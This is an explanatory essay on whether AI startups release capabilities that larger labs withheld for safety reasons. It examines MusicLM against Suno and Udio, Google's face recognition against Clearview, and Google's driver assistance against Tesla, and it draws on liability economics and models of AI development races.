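# Do startups release AI capabilities that larger labs have withheld for safety reasons?

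## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Withholding here means that a developer has a working capability and decides not to make it generally available. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a program that writes text, for nine months because it feared misuse. In 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits flaws in software, only to selected partners. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts both decisions. Other developers work on the same problems, often from the same published papers, and are free to judge the risk differently.

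The claim is that startups release AI capabilities that larger labs have withheld for safety reasons, and that competition leads them to do it. A large lab builds a capability, judges it unsafe and withholds it. A smaller developer sees unserved customers and a famous competitor staying out of the market, and releases something comparable. This can be called undercutting. If it is common, a leading lab's caution does little more than delay the public release of a capability and lose the lab some customers. Mollman (2023) made an early version of the claim in *Google created an A.I. tool that transforms hums and text*, writing that copyright worries were keeping Google from releasing its music generator MusicLM, but that startups "might be more willing to release such technology into the wild". Two startups, Suno and Udio, did later release such technology, so music is a good case for examining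 how much that kind of sequence proves.

### The forms withholding takes

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists six levels of release, from most closed to most open: fully closed, staged release, access on the developer's own servers, access through a programming interface, downloadable models, and fully open. Developers can withhold a system in several ways along this scale, and the simplest is not to release it at all. The public may then learn of the system from a paper and a page of samples, as with Google's image generator Imagen, but only the developer can run it. Because the developer also picks the samples, outsiders have trouble judging what the system can do.

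In a staged release, the developer makes a model available in steps, to more users or in larger versions, and watches for harm between steps. Under restricted access, only vetted users get the model. A developer that keeps the model behind its own interface can monitor those users and cut them off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) calls this arrangement "structured access", Shevlane's term. Solaiman noted that restricting a downloadable model works less well because researchers share files and passwords within their circles.

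A developer can also release a model with the capability removed, so that it refuses certain requests. The Decoder describes a broader practice of this kind after GPT-2, when firms mostly stopped holding models back and instead tested them, added safeguards and released them. Outsiders easily overlook this form of withholding because the product is on sale and the developer need not announce what it left out.

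How a lab withholds a capability determines what a rival can gain by offering it. If the lab releases nothing, the rival can compete for the whole market. If the lab restricts access, the rival's likely customers are the people who failed the vetting or never applied. If the lab removes a single capability from a model it releases, the rival only needs to supply that capability, and its model can be worse at everything else.

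### Size is relative

Whether a company counts as large or small depends on the date. OpenAI was small beside Google in 2022, and in January 2023 Mollman wrote that its partnership with Microsoft had spurred Google's parent company into action. Fortune (2026) grouped OpenAI with Google DeepMind and Anthropic as the older generation of AI companies and used "neolabs" only for firms started in the previous two years. A separate Fortune (2026) article put the growth of OpenAI's research and engineering staff at roughly 97% a year. OpenAI now has models of its own that it could withhold, and smaller firms are watching what it does with them.

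The word "startup" also doesn't settle which firm is small. Strictly, it means a young, privately funded firm, but journalists keep calling firms startups for a long time. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) used the word for Suno, which had a valuation of $5.4 billion and, by its own count, more than 100 million past and present users. The useful comparison is between the two firms' money, users and reputation when the smaller one released its product.

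### Four tests

A refusal by a large lab followed by a small firm's product is what undercutting would look like from outside. Several other things would look the same. To count as undercutting, a case has to pass four tests:

1. A larger developer had the capability and held it back.
2. Safety was the reason, and not cost, legal exposure or an unfinished product.
3. A smaller developer then released something comparable.
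4. Rivalry moved it to do so, and not ideology, research interest or a plan already under way.

Motives for withholding are usually mixed. Solaiman listed competition, intellectual property and misuse as reasons developers withhold code and training details that would help others copy a system. A firm with all three motives will naturally cite the most creditable one. A missing product does not show caution either, though outsiders might read it that way. Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro missed three release deadlines in 2026, and three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that this was because the company had not prioritized coding ability.

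A startup's model should count as comparable to the withheld one if it does what the lab considered dangerous, even if it is cruder overall. A model that refuses to do it should not count, however capable it is otherwise.

Rivalry is the hardest to establish, because it depends on what would have happened if the large lab had released its system at once. If the smaller developer would still have released its own at about the same time, the withholding made no difference. The best available evidence is when the firm started work, where its staff came from, and what its founders and investors said they were doing. Ideology also matters, because a group founded to be open would publish whatever Google decided. Solaiman found that the most open systems tended to come from smaller organisations whose founders had intended openness from the start, such as EleutherAI, a decentralised research collective.

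A case that doesn't support the claim may fit one of four other descriptions. In parallel development, a smaller developer releases a similar capability that it was already building. An equally large rival may release the capability, in which case competition may well be a cause, but small firms are not. Volunteers may rebuild the system from its published description. Or nobody may release it. Cases of this last kind don't make the news, so any collection of famous cases will make undercutting look more frequent than it is.

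### A hard example: MusicLM, Suno and Udio

*MusicLM* (Agostinelli, Denk and colleagues, 2023) described a Google system that turns a written description into music. One model, trained to place descriptions and recordings in the same numerical space, converts the text into a short code. A second uses that code to predict an outline of the piece, including much of its melody and rhythm, and further networks fill in the sound. Google trained the networks that generate the music on five million clips totaling 280,000 hours. In a listening test, raters heard two clips and chose the one that better fitted a caption. MusicLM won 312 of its 600 comparisons, against 158 for Riffusion and 97 for Mubert, two generators that the public could already use.

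The researchers named several risks, including "misappropriation of creative content", bias in the training data and cultural appropriation. To measure copying, they gave the outlining model openings of up to ten seconds from its training pieces, had it continue for five seconds and compared the result with the original. Fewer than 0.2% of the continuations matched exactly, and about 1% matched approximately. Even so, they called for more work on the risks and wrote that they had "no plans to release models at this point".

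Google had the capability but withheld it only briefly. On 10 May 2023, *Turn ideas into music with MusicLM* (Yim and Manickavasagam, 2023) invited the public to sign up for a trial. TechRadar's *Google has just launched an AI music generator* described a waitlist and small groups of testers, and 9to5Google (2023) reported that the tool would block certain requests that named artists or included vocals. In under four months, Google had moved from no release to restricted access with part of the capability removed. Restricting vocals may have removed little, because Agostinelli and colleagues had left lyrics and better vocal quality to future work. Google therefore could not yet do some of what it withheld from testers well.

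#### Is copyright risk a safety reason?

There is a fair argument that the risk of copying musicians' work counts as a safety reason. Copying would harm musicians, who have no say in the release, and the researchers treated it as a hazard of the model, using a test adapted from work on memorisation in language models. The worry had some basis. Rolling Stone India's *AI-Music Arms Race* reported in 2024 that the magazine's testers got two songs in one day from a pre-release version of Udio in a voice almost indistinguishable from the late Tom Petty's. Udio had a filter against this, but its co-founder David Ding admitted that it was not perfect.

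The potential damages for copyright infringement, however, are large enough that even a firm with no concern for musicians would hesitate. American law allows up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringes. Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future of AI* applies that limit to Suno, which has conceded that its training recordings presumably included some that the record companies own. The companies' original complaint of June 2024 listed 560 works, for a theoretical maximum of about $84 million. The 61,026 recordings that they later tried to add would raise it above $9 billion.

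One way to separate the two reasons is to ask whether a licence would solve the problem. It largely does when the problem is that music was copied for training. Warner settled with Suno in November 2025, and Axios reported that Suno built its 2026 models on licensed Warner music and data from its own users. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings*, Universal and Warner both settled with Udio and signed licensing deals. These deals changed who had given permission and who got paid, but the tools still make songs from text. A licence would not make a tool for breaking into computers harmless.

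Imitating a particular singer is different, because a record company's licence does not supply the singer's consent. Jason Isbell and other musicians sued Suno in 2026 on roughly that ground, accusing it of exploiting their identities. Suno says the claim has no merit. This part of the copyright worry is a safety concern, and Google addressed it by having MusicLM refuse requests for artists' names and vocals. The rest is better classed as legal exposure. MusicLM therefore only partly passes the test of motive, and nobody outside Google can say which concern mattered more. A court ruling that training on copyrighted music without a licence is lawful would help, because if firms then released freely, that would show legal risk had been stopping them. No such ruling had come by 30 October 2026. Suno was then still waiting for a decision on fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed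 copying, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026).

#### Did Google's restraint bring the startups in?

The startups released something comparable. Suno's third version, released in early 2024, stood out for realistic vocals, which Google had switched off. Udio followed within weeks, on $10 million in seed funding, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Udio CEO Andrew Sanchez on 'walled gardens' in AI music*. The contrast with Google is weaker on the imitation of named artists, because Udio had a filter and Suno blocked prompts for a known artist's likeness. Axios found Suno's block still in place in 2026.

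Evidence of rivalry with Google is much harder to find, at least for Suno. Its four founders started the company in 2022, according to Contrary Research, before Google had announced MusicLM. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, the chief executive said that they had at first thought generating good music would take far too much computing power, and had set out to build tools for making sense of audio. Then they found a way to compress sound very efficiently. They released an early version on the chat platform Discord because the image generator Midjourney had done well there. Founders' recollections call for some caution, but the founding date supports this one. Suno's investor Antonio Rodriguez came closer to the idea of undercutting more cautious rivals, because he was betting on a firm that would accept a risk others avoided. SiliconANGLE (2024) quoted him calling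 a lawsuit "the risk we had to underwrite" and saying that he probably would not have invested if Suno had started out with record-company deals. But the constraints he wanted Suno to escape were the record companies' terms, not Google's safety concerns.

Other developers also built music generators without waiting for Google. When MusicLM appeared, MediaPost noted that Riffusion, Boomy and OpenAI's Jukebox were already available. Meta, a large rival, built MusicGen, which *Sparks of Large Audio Models* (2023) describes as trained on licensed music. Volunteers worked from MusicLM's design, which Google had published in detail while keeping the model itself, and *A Survey of AI Music Generation Tools and Models* (2023) mentions their open-source versions.

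Udio is the more awkward case because its founders came from Google. The Information's *More Google DeepMind Staff Depart to Launch an AI Startup* reported that three researchers who had worked on image and music generation had left to start Uncharted Labs, the company behind Udio. It described them as the latest of several to leave after bureaucratic delays in launching products. The Decoder named Imagen and the music model Lyria among the systems they had worked on. Google's slowness seems to have helped create a competitor because people who wanted to ship products left, rather than because a rival noticed a gap in the market. The reports attributed that slowness to bureaucracy. The "arms race" in Rolling Stone India's headline was between Udio and Suno.

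Suno is best described as parallel development. On present evidence, Udio is not a case of undercutting, but it would be much closer to one if safety reviews caused the delays its founders left to escape.

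## Why releasing can pay a small firm when it does not pay a large one

When Udio's founders left Google, they went from a company with an enormous business to protect to one with almost nothing to lose. Economists have long studied how that difference affects a firm's willingness to take risks, mostly with factories, oil wells and power stations in mind. Together, their results give a simple rule for when a firm will release a dangerous capability. Under this rule, a small firm can release a capability that a large one withholds even if the small firm is no more reckless or less well informed, and both agree on how dangerous the capability is.

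### The decision rule

Suppose a firm has built a capability and cares only about money. It will release the capability if:

G > q × min(L, A) + q × R + C

G is the profit the firm expects from releasing, and q is the chance that the release causes serious harm. L is the amount the firm would owe in damages if that happened, and A is the value of everything the firm owns. The firm would pay min(L, A), the smaller of the two, because it cannot pay out more than it has. R is the damage that the harm would do to the firm's other business. C is the profit the firm would lose on its existing products as customers moved to the new one. C is not multiplied by q because the firm loses those sales even if the release causes no harm.

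Suppose G is $50 million, q is 1% and L is $10 billion, leaving out R and C. A firm rich enough to pay in full expects to lose 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million. That is twice what it stands to gain, so it withholds. A firm worth $200 million can't lose more than that, so it expects to lose only 1% of $200 million, or $2 million, and it releases. The expected harm is $100 million whichever firm releases, but if the small firm does, the victims bear $98 million of it. With these numbers, any firm worth less than $5 billion does better by releasing.

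Even without legal liability, lost business elsewhere (R) and losses to existing products (C) can make releasing worthwhile for a startup but not for a large firm. Suppose the harm would cost the large firm $4 billion in business elsewhere, and the new product would take $20 million from its existing ones. With a 1% chance of harm, the firm's expected cost is $40 million plus $20 million, or $60 million, which is more than the $50 million gain. A startup with no other products has neither cost.

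### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

The idea that a firm's losses are capped comes from *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986). A firm is "judgment proof" if it cannot pay the full amount a court orders. Shavell's example was an electric utility with $100 million in assets that might build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, only because it could never lose more than that $100 million.

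In Shavell's model, a firm chooses a level of care, x, which costs it x and lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). The socially best level minimises x + p(x)L, where L is the harm an accident would cause. A risk-neutral firm that can pay only up to its assets, A, minimises x + p(x)A instead, so it takes too little care when A is smaller than L. In a note, Shavell applied the same reasoning to whether the firm should undertake the activity at all. The firm goes ahead whenever its benefit exceeds x + p(x)A, though it should do so only if the benefit exceeds x + p(x)L. The firm's condition is the liability part of the release rule, with the cost of care subtracted from G.

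Care matters because one firm may release a more dangerous product than the other. Suppose safeguards costing $5 million would cut the chance of harm from 1% to 0.5%.

| | Firm able to pay $10 billion | Firm with $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from release | $50 million | $50 million |
| Expected cost without safeguards | $100 million | $2 million |
| Expected cost with safeguards | $55 million | $6 million |
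| Most profitable choice | Withhold | Release without safeguards |

The safeguards cost $5 million and would prevent $50 million of expected harm, but the small firm doesn't buy them because they would save it only $1 million. Insurance doesn't easily solve this, because a firm with few assets has little reason to buy it. As Shavell pointed out, someone with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends seven-tenths of the premium covering losses he would never have had to pay.

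All of this assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law required. Shavell found that negligence gives firms with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care, because a firm that takes proper care escapes liability entirely. In the example, the small firm would buy the safeguards if its assets exceeded $500 million under negligence, compared with $1 billion under strict liability. But if courts treated the safeguards as proper care, the large firm could also release, spending $5 million on them and owing nothing for any harm. The difference between the two firms therefore depends partly on what courts would accept as proper care from an AI developer.

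Later work complicates the argument about care but leaves in place the cap on what the firm can lose. When a nearly bankrupt firm spends money on precautions, it leaves less for its victims to collect, so it is partly spending at their expense. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* finds that such a firm may take too much precaution under certain conditions, though never where precaution reduces only the size of the harm. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* reverses Shavell's comparison, finding that firms take more care under strict liability than under negligence when care costs money, as safety testing does.

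Large firms can be judgment proof too. Shavell mentioned drugs with adverse side effects and releases of toxic substances as sources of harm that could exceed even a large enterprise's assets. If an AI system could cause trillions of dollars of damage, every developer would be in the position of the small firm in the example, and liability would not make any of them careful enough.

### Existing products and reputation

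In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Arrow argued that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer would, because the invention partly replaces profits the monopolist already earns. Economists call this the replacement effect. If a lab earns $300 million a year from one model and would earn $350 million from a better one that replaced it, the lab gains only $50 million a year by releasing the better model. A newcomer that could take over the whole market with that model would gain $350 million a year.

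Arrow's result applies to a monopolist that feels secure, and leading AI labs do not feel secure. It also concerned cheaper ways of making an existing product. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that the ranking can reverse when the invention is a new product sold alongside the old one. In its model, a firm that sells both has more reason to innovate than a newcomer facing a rival, provided that the new product is the better of the two. This is partly because a single owner can set the two prices together, whereas two owners would compete and drive them down. C is therefore likely to be large only for a capability that does the same job as something the lab already sells. It was close to zero for MusicLM, since Google had no music generator on the market.

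Only the terms containing q relate to danger, so a lab that holds a product back because of C is not withholding it for safety, even if it says it is.

R is harder to measure. In the usual economic account of reputation, which goes back to Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), a firm behaves well when it expects to earn more from future customers than it could gain by cheating present ones. A company with a search engine, an email service and an advertising business has many future customers, and a scandal in one product may lead them to distrust the others. Lawmakers may also respond with rules that cover the whole company. A startup with one product has less to lose from a scandal, and some AI laws would not apply to it because they cover only firms above a certain size.

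### What investors add

Founders usually have most of their wealth and several years of their lives in a single company, so one might expect them to avoid gambling with it. But venture investors own parts of many startups and earn most of their returns from the few that succeed. A company's creditors also usually cannot pursue its shareholders for more than they put in.

Suppose an investor has equal stakes in 40 startups. Each startup can hold back a risky product and be worth $8 million for certain, or release it and have a 10% chance of being worth $200 million and a 90% chance of being worth nothing. Releasing is worth $20 million on average. A founder might sensibly prefer the certain $8 million, but the investor would want all 40 to release. If the startups' outcomes are independent, there is about a 98% chance that at least one succeeds. The investor would lose some of this advantage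 if a scandal at one startup turned customers or lawmakers against the others.

Suno's investor Antonio Rodriguez was thinking along these lines when he described a lawsuit as a risk to underwrite. The venture capitalist David Scalzo made a smaller bet of this kind on Clearview AI, a face recognition startup. According to getAbstract's summary of the journalist Kashmir Hill's book about the company, he invested $200,000 despite the legal danger of copying millions of photos without consent. He had been impressed by how well the software worked. These two examples are weak evidence about investors in general.

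### Evidence from other hazardous industries

Studies of pollution and workplace hazards support the idea that firms respond to limits on what they can lose. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, compared American industries with different levels of long-term danger. They estimated that attempts to avoid liability raised the number of small corporations by roughly 20% between 1967 and 1980. This is little evidence of how carefully each small firm behaved.

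Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, came closer to measuring care. A 1998 US Supreme Court ruling gave parent companies more protection from the cost of cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. The ruling changed the law for only some subsidiaries, so Akey and Appel could compare them with the others before and after it. Toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% at the subsidiaries whose parents gained protection. The increase didn't come from higher production, so the plants seem to have invested less in pollution control.

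*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) is the most useful comparison because it covers small and large firms in the same business. Texas began to require financial guarantees from oil and gas producers, which made it harder for them to escape clean-up costs through bankruptcy. Small producers' environmental records improved and their output fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. Under the release rule, we would expect this result if a government raised the amount that small firms could lose.

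These studies show that the effect exists, but it would be a mistake to apply their estimates of its size to AI, because pollution leaves measurable traces and the law on who pays for it is much more settled than the law on harm from AI models.

### Reasons to doubt the rule

A single scandal can destroy a startup, while a large company has other income to rely on, but the startup can still lose only what it is worth. If the startup in the example is worth $200 million and would gain $50 million from releasing, holding back is the better choice only if the chance of being destroyed exceeds 25%. A startup with nothing else to sell may also fail if it doesn't release. The risk of a scandal gives founders a stronger reason to hold back than it gives their investors, because a founder's damaged reputation would follow them to their next company.

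Large firms can absorb fines, but they would still rather avoid them. Facebook paid $650 million to settle claims over its use of face recognition in Illinois, less than 1% of its revenue in 2020. Even for a firm that size, a fine matters unless it is small compared with the profit from breaking the law.

Large firms release risky products too, partly because a company with a billion users can expect a much larger G than a startup can. If G were $500 million in the example instead of $50 million, the large firm would release with or without the safeguards. Size raises both the possible gain and the possible loss, and the rule doesn't determine which grows faster. The rule does give a reason to expect small firms to release first when the danger is large compared with the profit. This is a narrower claim than saying that small firms are generally less careful.

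### Google's face recognition and Clearview AI

On 31 May 2011 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said of face recognition, "We actually built that technology and we withheld it." Consumer Watchdog's *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?* quotes him as adding that, as far as he knew, it was the only technology Google had built and then decided to stop. Schmidt told an audience in Minnesota that the system had a 50% chance of identifying someone from a front-on photo if at least 13 pictures of them were online, the Star Tribune reported. He also expected another company to sell the technology. "Some company, by the way, is going to cross that line," he said at a conference that month, according to Newser's *Google* (2011).

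Schmidt said Google held the technology back because people could use it in a "very bad way", but his other remarks point to R. He worried that popularising face recognition might lead governments to pass broad laws with unintended consequences, according to IAPP's *Schmidt* (2011). Google had also recently embarrassed itself with Buzz, a social network that exposed the names of the people its users emailed most. ITPro's *Google keeping face recognition under wraps over privacy criticisms* reported that Schmidt saw holding the technology back as a sign that Google had listened to its critics. Consumer Watchdog doubted that privacy was the real motive. But the feared laws and bad publicity would have been reactions to a real danger to privacy, so this case passes the test of motive more easily than MusicLM.

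According to SiliconANGLE's (2023) review of Hill's book, Google, Facebook, Microsoft, IBM, Apple and Amazon ended face-recognition projects because they were afraid to deploy them. Hill wrote that Facebook "could afford to bide its time until some other company broke through".

#### What Clearview had to lose

Hoan Ton-That and Richard Schwartz founded Clearview in 2017. It copied photos from public websites without asking the people in them for permission, and turned each face into a set of measurements. A customer could upload a stranger's photo and get back other photos of that person, with links to where each had appeared. By early 2020 the database held three billion images, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois in *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation*. Clearview sold access mainly to police forces and retailers. The product was at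 least as dangerous as what Google had held back.

Clearview was in much the same position as the small firm in the invented example. An Illinois law on biometric data, such as fingerprints and face measurements, allows damages of $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. If the database included ten million people from Illinois, damages of $1,000 each would come to $10 billion. That figure is theoretical because the state's highest court has not settled whether judges must award the full amount. Clearview was worth an estimated $225 million in January 2024 and presumably close to nothing in 2017, when its founders made their decision, so most of what it could later lose existed only because they had gone ahead.

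The lawsuits also show how limited assets reduce what victims can collect. In the federal appeals court opinion *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, Hamilton (2026) called Clearview "an undercapitalized start-up". The mediator, a retired judge, had said that the company could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions of dollars. The plaintiffs therefore agreed to take the equivalent of a 23% stake in Clearview, worth about $51.75 million on paper. Hamilton compared this with earlier biometric settlements of $650 million by Facebook, $100 million by Google, $92 million by TikTok and $35 million by Snap, and found the amount commensurate after accounting for the defendants' resources and the number of victims. The plaintiffs also had reason to limit their demand, since a larger stake might have scared off the new investors Clearview needed.

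#### Fines and settlements up to October 2026

On 13 July 2026 the appeals court cancelled the settlement's March 2025 approval and sent the case back to the lower court, because nobody had separately represented the people outside the four states whose residents would get the largest shares. The court did not object in principle to paying victims with a stake in the company.

An earlier settlement, with the American Civil Liberties Union in May 2022, changed the business more. It permanently barred Clearview from giving private parties access to its database except where the Illinois law allows, and Clearview now serves only government agencies and their contractors. But the settlement cost Clearview little. The company announced that it would pay $250,000 in legal fees and no damages, and its lawyer called the outcome "a huge win".

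European regulators have imposed large fines but achieved less. The Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview $33.7 million in 2024 and threatened up to $5.6 million more if it didn't comply. Clearview never contested the decision and so lost the right to appeal, according to TRT World's *Dutch watchdog levies fine on Clearview over 'illegal database' of faces*. Vlačihová, in *60 miliard tváří* ("60 billion faces"), treats the company as a test of whether Europe can enforce its data protection law, and judges that it is going badly so far.

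In Britain, the Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022. A first tribunal held that British data protection law did not cover Clearview's activities, but a higher one overturned that finding in October 2025. The higher tribunal sent back the question of whether the fine should stand, according to RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026). Clearview then took the question of jurisdiction to the Court of Appeal, which scheduled three days of argument from 19 October 2026, according to Rijo's *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (2026). The company may be more worried about an order to delete data, which it has argued could end its business, according to Burt's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (2026).

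Clearview AI grew after a public scandal, although its history also gives some support to the view that scandal hurts startups. *Your Face Is Not Your Own* (Hill, 2021) reports that the founders had worried about how people would respond, and that few people outside law enforcement had known the company existed. Hill revealed its activities in January 2020, and the district court found that its government contracts had dried up during the litigation that followed. But its database had grown to about ten billion images by October 2021, and Hill reported in a newsletter that year, *What we learned about Clearview AI* (Hill, 2021), that the company had grown after the backlash.

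#### Did Google's decision lead to Clearview?

The release rule explains why Clearview could release a product like the one Google withheld, but it doesn't show that Google's restraint prompted the release. Six years passed between Schmidt's announcement and Clearview's founding, and people put far more photos online in that time. The district court described the founders as seeing an opportunity in those photos. A successful Google product might have left less room for Clearview, but it might also have led to the laws that Schmidt feared. Evidence of rivalry could be, for example, an early pitch to investors that described Google's and Facebook's caution as an opening for Clearview. Without such evidence, Clearview meets the tests for a withheld capability, a safety reason and a comparable product, but not the test of rivalry.

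### Google's driver assistance and Tesla's Autopilot

Google's decision to abandon a driver-assistance product is better evidence of caution, because it followed a test. The company had developed software that could drive a car on highways while a person watched the road and stayed ready to take over, and it saw this as a quick way to get a product to market. It lent cars to employees and filmed them. In 2017 Reuters reported that the recordings, made in 2013, showed people napping, putting on makeup and using their phones at up to 56 miles an hour. John Krafcik, the head of Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, said that drivers who had stopped paying attention found it hard to take control again. Google dropped the product and worked instead on cars that would not need a driver.

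Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015. Autopilot steered the car and kept its distance from other traffic, but it relied on the driver to stay alert, which was the weakness Google had found. Tesla was much smaller than Google's parent, with revenue of about $4 billion that year compared with about $75 billion.

G and R help explain the difference here. Tesla already sold cars, so the feature could bring in money at once and make the cars more attractive. Google sold none, and a fatal accident with a half-automated product could have damaged its much larger ambition of replacing drivers altogether. Limited assets don't explain the difference, because Tesla had several billion dollars in assets and could pay for the consequences of an ordinary crash. In August 2025, a Florida jury ordered it to pay about $243 million over a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot, which would have ruined many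 startups but not Tesla.

The timing doesn't suggest that Tesla was responding to Google's withdrawal. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, was already talking publicly about an autopilot in 2013, the year Google filmed its employees. Tesla was also competing with other carmakers. Mercedes-Benz was selling cars with steering assistance by then, and General Motors, a far larger company than Tesla, announced a hands-free highway system in 2014. Tesla would have had good reason to build Autopilot even if Google had sold its product, so this is parallel development. Internal messages showing that Tesla sped up or expanded the project because Google had withdrawn would change that judgment.

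## What the presence of rivals adds to the decision

The release rule treats each firm as though it decided alone. But a lab that withholds a capability controls only its own release, and other developers may be close behind. If there are enough of them, one will probably release the capability even if they all ignore one another. Competition becomes a factor only if they respond to one another.

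### Number alone

Suppose 20 developers can build a dangerous capability and each has a 5% chance of deciding to release it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95^20, or 36%, so the chance that at least one releases it is 64%. With 5 developers the chance of a release is 23%, and with 50 it is 92%. In general, if n developers each release with probability p, the chance of at least one release is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

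Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that a group can release too often even if every member wants only the common good. Suppose releasing a capability would do $100 million more harm than good, and each developer estimates the balance for itself and releases if its estimate is positive. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $61 million, about one developer in 20 will release. The outcome then depends on whichever developer makes the largest error in favour of release. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, started from a similar problem at auctions, where the winner is the bidder with the highest estimate of the item’s value and so may have paid too much.

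The curse doesn't require competition. Suppose two large labs and 20 startups can build the capability, and all 22 have the same 5% chance of releasing it. If any of them releases it, the first release will come from a startup 91% of the time, because there are more startups. Outsiders would see the large labs hold back and a startup go ahead, and might conclude that the startup had seen a competitive opportunity.

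But developers' decisions are unlikely to be fully independent. They read the same research and run similar tests, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared evidence makes the danger look slight, in which case each of the 20 developers has a 41% chance of releasing. Otherwise each has a 1% chance. Each developer's overall chance is still 5%, but the chance that at least one releases is 26%, compared with 64% if they decided independently.

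Developers also watch each other, and one that sees 19 others holding back has some reason to think it has underestimated the danger. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse does not affect every kind of agent. A developer that knows its judgement is fallible can compensate by acting more cautiously. To keep the total chance of a release at 5%, each of 20 independent developers would have to cut its own chance to about 0.26%. A well-meaning developer might do that, but a firm that keeps the profit and bears little of the harm has much less reason to.

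*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to Bostrom and colleagues' proposed remedy, a "principle of conformity" that would discourage people from acting alone. According to the paper, Bostrom and colleagues conceded that the historical record does not support this principle. The objection has some force for AI because a large lab can overestimate a danger, and having many developers makes it more likely that one of them corrects the mistake.

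### A race to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models developers who do respond to one another. Several teams race to build the first AI, and each badly wants to win because it expects that AI to be very powerful. Each team chooses how many precautions to take, and taking fewer lets it go faster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

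In a simplified version, each team has a random skill score between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its speed is its skill minus its safety, and the fastest team wins. A winner that chose a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of building a safe AI and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Each team cares only about winning safely.

Suppose the teams know each other's skill and the best team leads the next by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the other team could win by choosing anything below 0.5. It would then have almost an even chance of a safe win, instead of getting nothing. The leader therefore can't choose a safety level above 0.3, the size of its lead, without risking a loss. With more teams in the race, the best two are likely to be closer together, so the winner takes less care.

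Teams are less tempted to cut precautions if none of them knows any team's skill, including its own. A small cut changes the result only if the team is just behind the leader, and the team can't tell whether it is. The table gives the chance of disaster in this simplified version.

| Number of teams | Maximum skill | Nobody knows the teams' skills | Everyone knows the teams' skills |
|---|---|---|---|
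| 2 | 4 | 0% | 23% |
| 5 | 4 | 20% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

*Racing to the precipice* also found that more information about rivals increases the danger, and that extra teams and enmity between teams can increase it too. If each team in the simplified version valued a rival's safe success half as much as its own, the leader with an advantage of 0.3 could maintain a safety level of 0.6. Extra teams and enmity increase the danger more when taking risks matters more than skill.

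The model predicts that the leader will take fewer precautions as weaker teams catch up, which differs from the claim that startups release what a leader has held back. The model also assumes that finishing first is what counts. That may be reasonable for an AI that would transform the world, but the second firm to release a music generator can still sell it.

### When to release

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models a market in which a firm that releases later can still sell its product. Two identical firms have each developed a technology that may be unsafe. Each can release it in the first period, or test it during that period and decide in the second whether to release it. Releasing the technology reveals whether it is safe, and a firm withdraws an unsafe one after a single period. Testing can miss a danger but never flags a safe technology as unsafe.

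Choi and colleagues make two further assumptions that link the firms. The first is that their risks are correlated, because AI developers build on similar methods, so if one firm's technology is unsafe, the other's is more likely to be unsafe too. The second is that a firm that releases first with a safe technology keeps more than half the market when its rival enters later. They give several reasons for this advantage, including the data that early users provide and the difficulty of switching products.

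Suppose a safe technology earns $100 million per period from the whole market, an unsafe one costs its maker $100 million in damages, and a firm's technology has a 55% chance of being unsafe. A firm that releases alone in the first period expects to lose $10 million in that period. Suppose also that testing is perfect and that the two firms' technologies are either both safe or both unsafe. The firms would earn most in total by waiting, but whether they wait depends on how much of the market the first mover would keep. The table shows one firm's expected profit over both periods, in millions of dollars.

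| First mover's later share | Both wait | It releases first, rival waits | It waits, rival releases first | Both release at once | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22.5 | 17 | 18 | 17.5 | Both wait |
| 70% | 22.5 | 21.5 | 13.5 | 17.5 | Both wait or both release |
| 80% | 22.5 | 26 | 9 | 17.5 | Both release |

If the first mover would keep 80%, each firm earns more by releasing early, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release early and earn $17.5 million each, although they would have earned $22.5 million each if both had waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

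At 70%, a firm does better to wait if it expects its rival to wait, and to release if it expects its rival to release, because waiting would then lose it too much of the market. Both may therefore release early only because each expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by FOMO (fear of missing out) and find that it greatly widens the range of conditions under which firms release too early.

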